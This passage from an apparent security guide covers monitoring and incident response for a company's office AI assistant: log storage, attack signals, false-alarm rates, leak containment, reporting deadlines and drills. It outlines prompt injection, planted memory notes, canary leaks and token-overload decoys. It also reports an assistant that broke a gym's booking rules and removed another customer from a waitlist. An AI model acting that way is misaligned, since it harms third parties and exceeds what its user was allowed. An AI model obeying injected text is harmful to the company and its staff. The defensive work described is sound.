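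The company can keep its logs in two stores. One holds measurements, such as times, tool names and token counts, which most of the security staff can see. The other holds the text, and opening it requires a reason and a second person's approval. Some logging services, such as the one AWS describes, can mask sensitive data automatically. Replacing each card number with its own consistent code is more useful than replacing them all with the same row of asterisks, which would make it hard to tell whose number leaked.

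The General Data Protection Regulation sets no fixed period for keeping such logs, but it requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The office company might keep measurements for a year and text for 60 days. The record of where a stored note came from should be an exception and last as long as the note does, because a planted note can take effect months later. If the company suspects an attack, it should suspend automatic deletion.

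### Signals and the attacks they suggest

| Signal | Possible attack | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An action unrelated to the request | An instruction in a mail, page or document | An odd route to what the employee wanted |
| Data sent to a new destination | A leak by mail or web request | A new customer |
| A changed memory | A planted note | A real preference |
| A canary outside the company | A leak | A test that nobody announced |
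| More tokens per request | Prolonged reasoning or repeated tool calls | A new model or harder work |
| Spending from an unfamiliar account | A stolen key | A new team that nobody registered |
| A mail sent with the assistant's key but missing from the traces | A stolen key used outside the assistant | A fault in the logging |

An assistant can take an unrelated action without being attacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and also removed another customer from a waiting list. The report mentions no attacker, and the assistant seems to have been pursuing its own user's request. A trace would help distinguish such a case from an attack by showing whether any outside text contained instructions to take the action.

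Software that compares each action only with the latest message could miss some of these signals. The attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need*, for example, took effect only after the victim's next message. The software should compare each action with everything the employee has asked for in the conversation and with any outside text that entered earlier.

### Overload behind correct answers

An attack like OverThink leaves the answers correct, so checking their quality won't reveal it. Australian government guidance, summarised in Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, includes operating costs and latency among the things to monitor, though the attack may still not show up in company-wide totals.

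Suppose the office assistant handles 10,000 requests a day at 3,700 tokens each. A web page with a decoy enters the context in 50 of them and raises their use to 23,200 tokens each. Daily token use rises by only 2.6%. At the GPT-5.5 Pro prices used earlier, the daily bill rises by $263, or about 7%, and a busy day could easily cause the same increase. Totals for each employee wouldn't help much either, because the 50 requests come from many people.

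Grouping requests by the documents they retrieved makes the attack obvious, because requests that retrieved the page used 6.3 times as many tokens as usual. The comparison should be with similar tasks, since a page that people mainly use for long reports will also have a high average token count. This method doesn't depend on recognising the decoy's wording.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, including 100 attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

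The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates, assuming that a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% | 16 hours |

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of real alarms in the first row. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more because it applies to the other 999,900 requests.

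The false alarm rate is also hard to measure. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could still have a rate of 1%, by the same calculation as for a clean penetration test. To show that the rate is probably below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

The office assistant receives far fewer requests, so its staff can tolerate a lower share of real alarms. If it faces one attack in 20 working days, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise about 20 false alarms in that time. Only about 4% of the alarms would be real, but the staff could manage one check a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would face 100 false alarms a day and would probably stop reading them carefully.

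Requiring two signals can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each had the rates in the first row and made their mistakes independently, requiring both would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice, their mistakes often coincide. For example, an assistant writing a long report on a new customer might both use many tokens and contact a new website. OWASP instead suggests a sequence of fast keyword checks, closer analysis of suspicious prompts, and human review of the riskiest. But an attack that the first check misses never reaches the others, and EchoLeak succeeded partly because its wording looked ordinary.

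A canary is different because nobody has a legitimate reason to send it outside. One appearance justifies an immediate response.

The company should also decide in advance which alarms trigger an automatic response. One of OWASP's example rules disables an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes. This would suit a public service, but all 500 office employees may share one address and one key, so one employee's faulty script could shut the assistant down for the whole company. The company could avoid this by counting failures for each employee account and suspending only the account that exceeds the limit.

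### Responding to a leak

Suppose a canary from the finance director's folder appears in a mail to an unknown address. The company responds in this order:

1. **Stop the risky tool.** The person on duty switches off outgoing mail from the assistant for everyone, using the software's controls and not a message to the model. Running and scheduled tasks must stop too. Document search can continue if the traces give no reason to suspect it.
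2. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the mailbox key that the assistant used and any password or key that appeared in the affected context. It first saves a list of active logins, because cancelling a key may erase it.
3. **Preserve records.** Investigators copy the traces, the suspicious mail, the stored notes, the search index and the settings. They ask the model supplier and the mail host to keep their logs as well.
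4. **Find other users who received the content.** Investigators search mailboxes, shared folders and past contexts for the sender, the text and similar wording. They separate people who merely received the mail from those whose assistant read it and those whose assistant acted on it.
5. **Clean memory and documents.** They remove the planted text and any notes or summaries the assistant made from it, then rebuild the search index, which may contain its own copy. If they can't tell which notes are affected, they restore the notes from before the mail arrived.
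6. **Restore service.** After repairing the weakness and testing the repair on the isolated copy, the company turns outgoing mail back on for a small group, watches it closely and then extends it to everyone.
7. **Notify those affected.** These may include employees, customers, the owner of leaked prices and a regulator.
8. **Add the case to the tests.** The new test should check both that the attack fails and that the signal which revealed it still raises an alarm.

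The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack, which seems to conflict with this order. But copying can take hours, and data may be leaking the whole time. Switching off a tool destroys little evidence, while resetting memory or deleting an email can destroy a lot. The company can therefore switch off the tool immediately, as long as it makes the copies before it resets or deletes anything.

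An overload attack needs different measures in the first two steps. The company removes the decoy document from the search, lowers the work limit, or suspends the account that sends the requests. If a thief is using the company's key with the supplier, only cancelling that key will stop the spending.

If investigators use an AI model to summarise thousands of traces, the attacker's text in those traces could manipulate the model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in isolation. The model should have no tools and no access to other company data, and a person should check its conclusions against the original records.

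OWASP recommends scoring severity from 1 to 4 in several areas, such as damage to the service and exposure of data, then using the highest score for the whole incident. The canary itself is harmless, but if the same email also contained the director's real files, the leak would deserve a 4 even if the assistant was otherwise working perfectly. For its most severe level, OWASP gives example targets of under 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. A company with nobody on duty at night can't meet the 15-minute target.

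### Reporting duties

Lawyers should start work as soon as the company confirms a leak, because legal deadlines can pass before the investigation ends. The Coalition for Secure AI names the main reporting laws and advises getting legal counsel, since the duties vary by country and industry. The table gives the deadlines under four of these laws and their rules.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline |
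|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
| NIS2 (EU) | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as energy or health | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
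| DORA (EU) | A major technology incident at a financial company | First notice within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| HIPAA (US) | A breach of unsecured health data at a covered organisation | Affected people without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |

The General Data Protection Regulation's 72-hour limit for reporting a breach includes weekends, but a company that doesn't yet have all the facts can report in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the lawyers should check the current text. All 50 US states have breach laws too. CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure, leaves the details of its reporting duties to a final rule, so companies it may cover need to check whether that rule is in force.

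For the office company, the duty depends on what the mail contained. A leaked contract price isn't normally personal data, but the contract may require the company to tell the other party. If the mail contained employees' salaries or medical notes, data protection rules would apply. EU data protection law applies only if personal data is affected, so it doesn't cover all the attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility that the Coalition for Secure AI counts as breaches. The company must document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

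### Response drills

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an attack, as well as practical drills with measured response times. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off the assistant, but only a drill can show whether the switch works and whether scheduled tasks keep running afterward.

The office company could run a drill without warning most of the staff on duty. It would send a harmless planted mail to a test account in production and have a tester get the canary sent out. It would then measure the time until the alarm went off, until outgoing mail stopped and until the staff had a complete list of recipients. If the repaired assistant ignores the planted mail, the tester can send the canary directly, since the drill tests the people and the alarms. Another drill could start with a rise in token use but no wrong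 answers, to test whether anyone responds to an overload attack before the bill arrives.

Drills should also test how the responders communicate. OWASP suggests a second channel outside the company's systems. This is especially important for the office assistant, because it can search the responders' mail, and an attacker who still controls it could read their plans.
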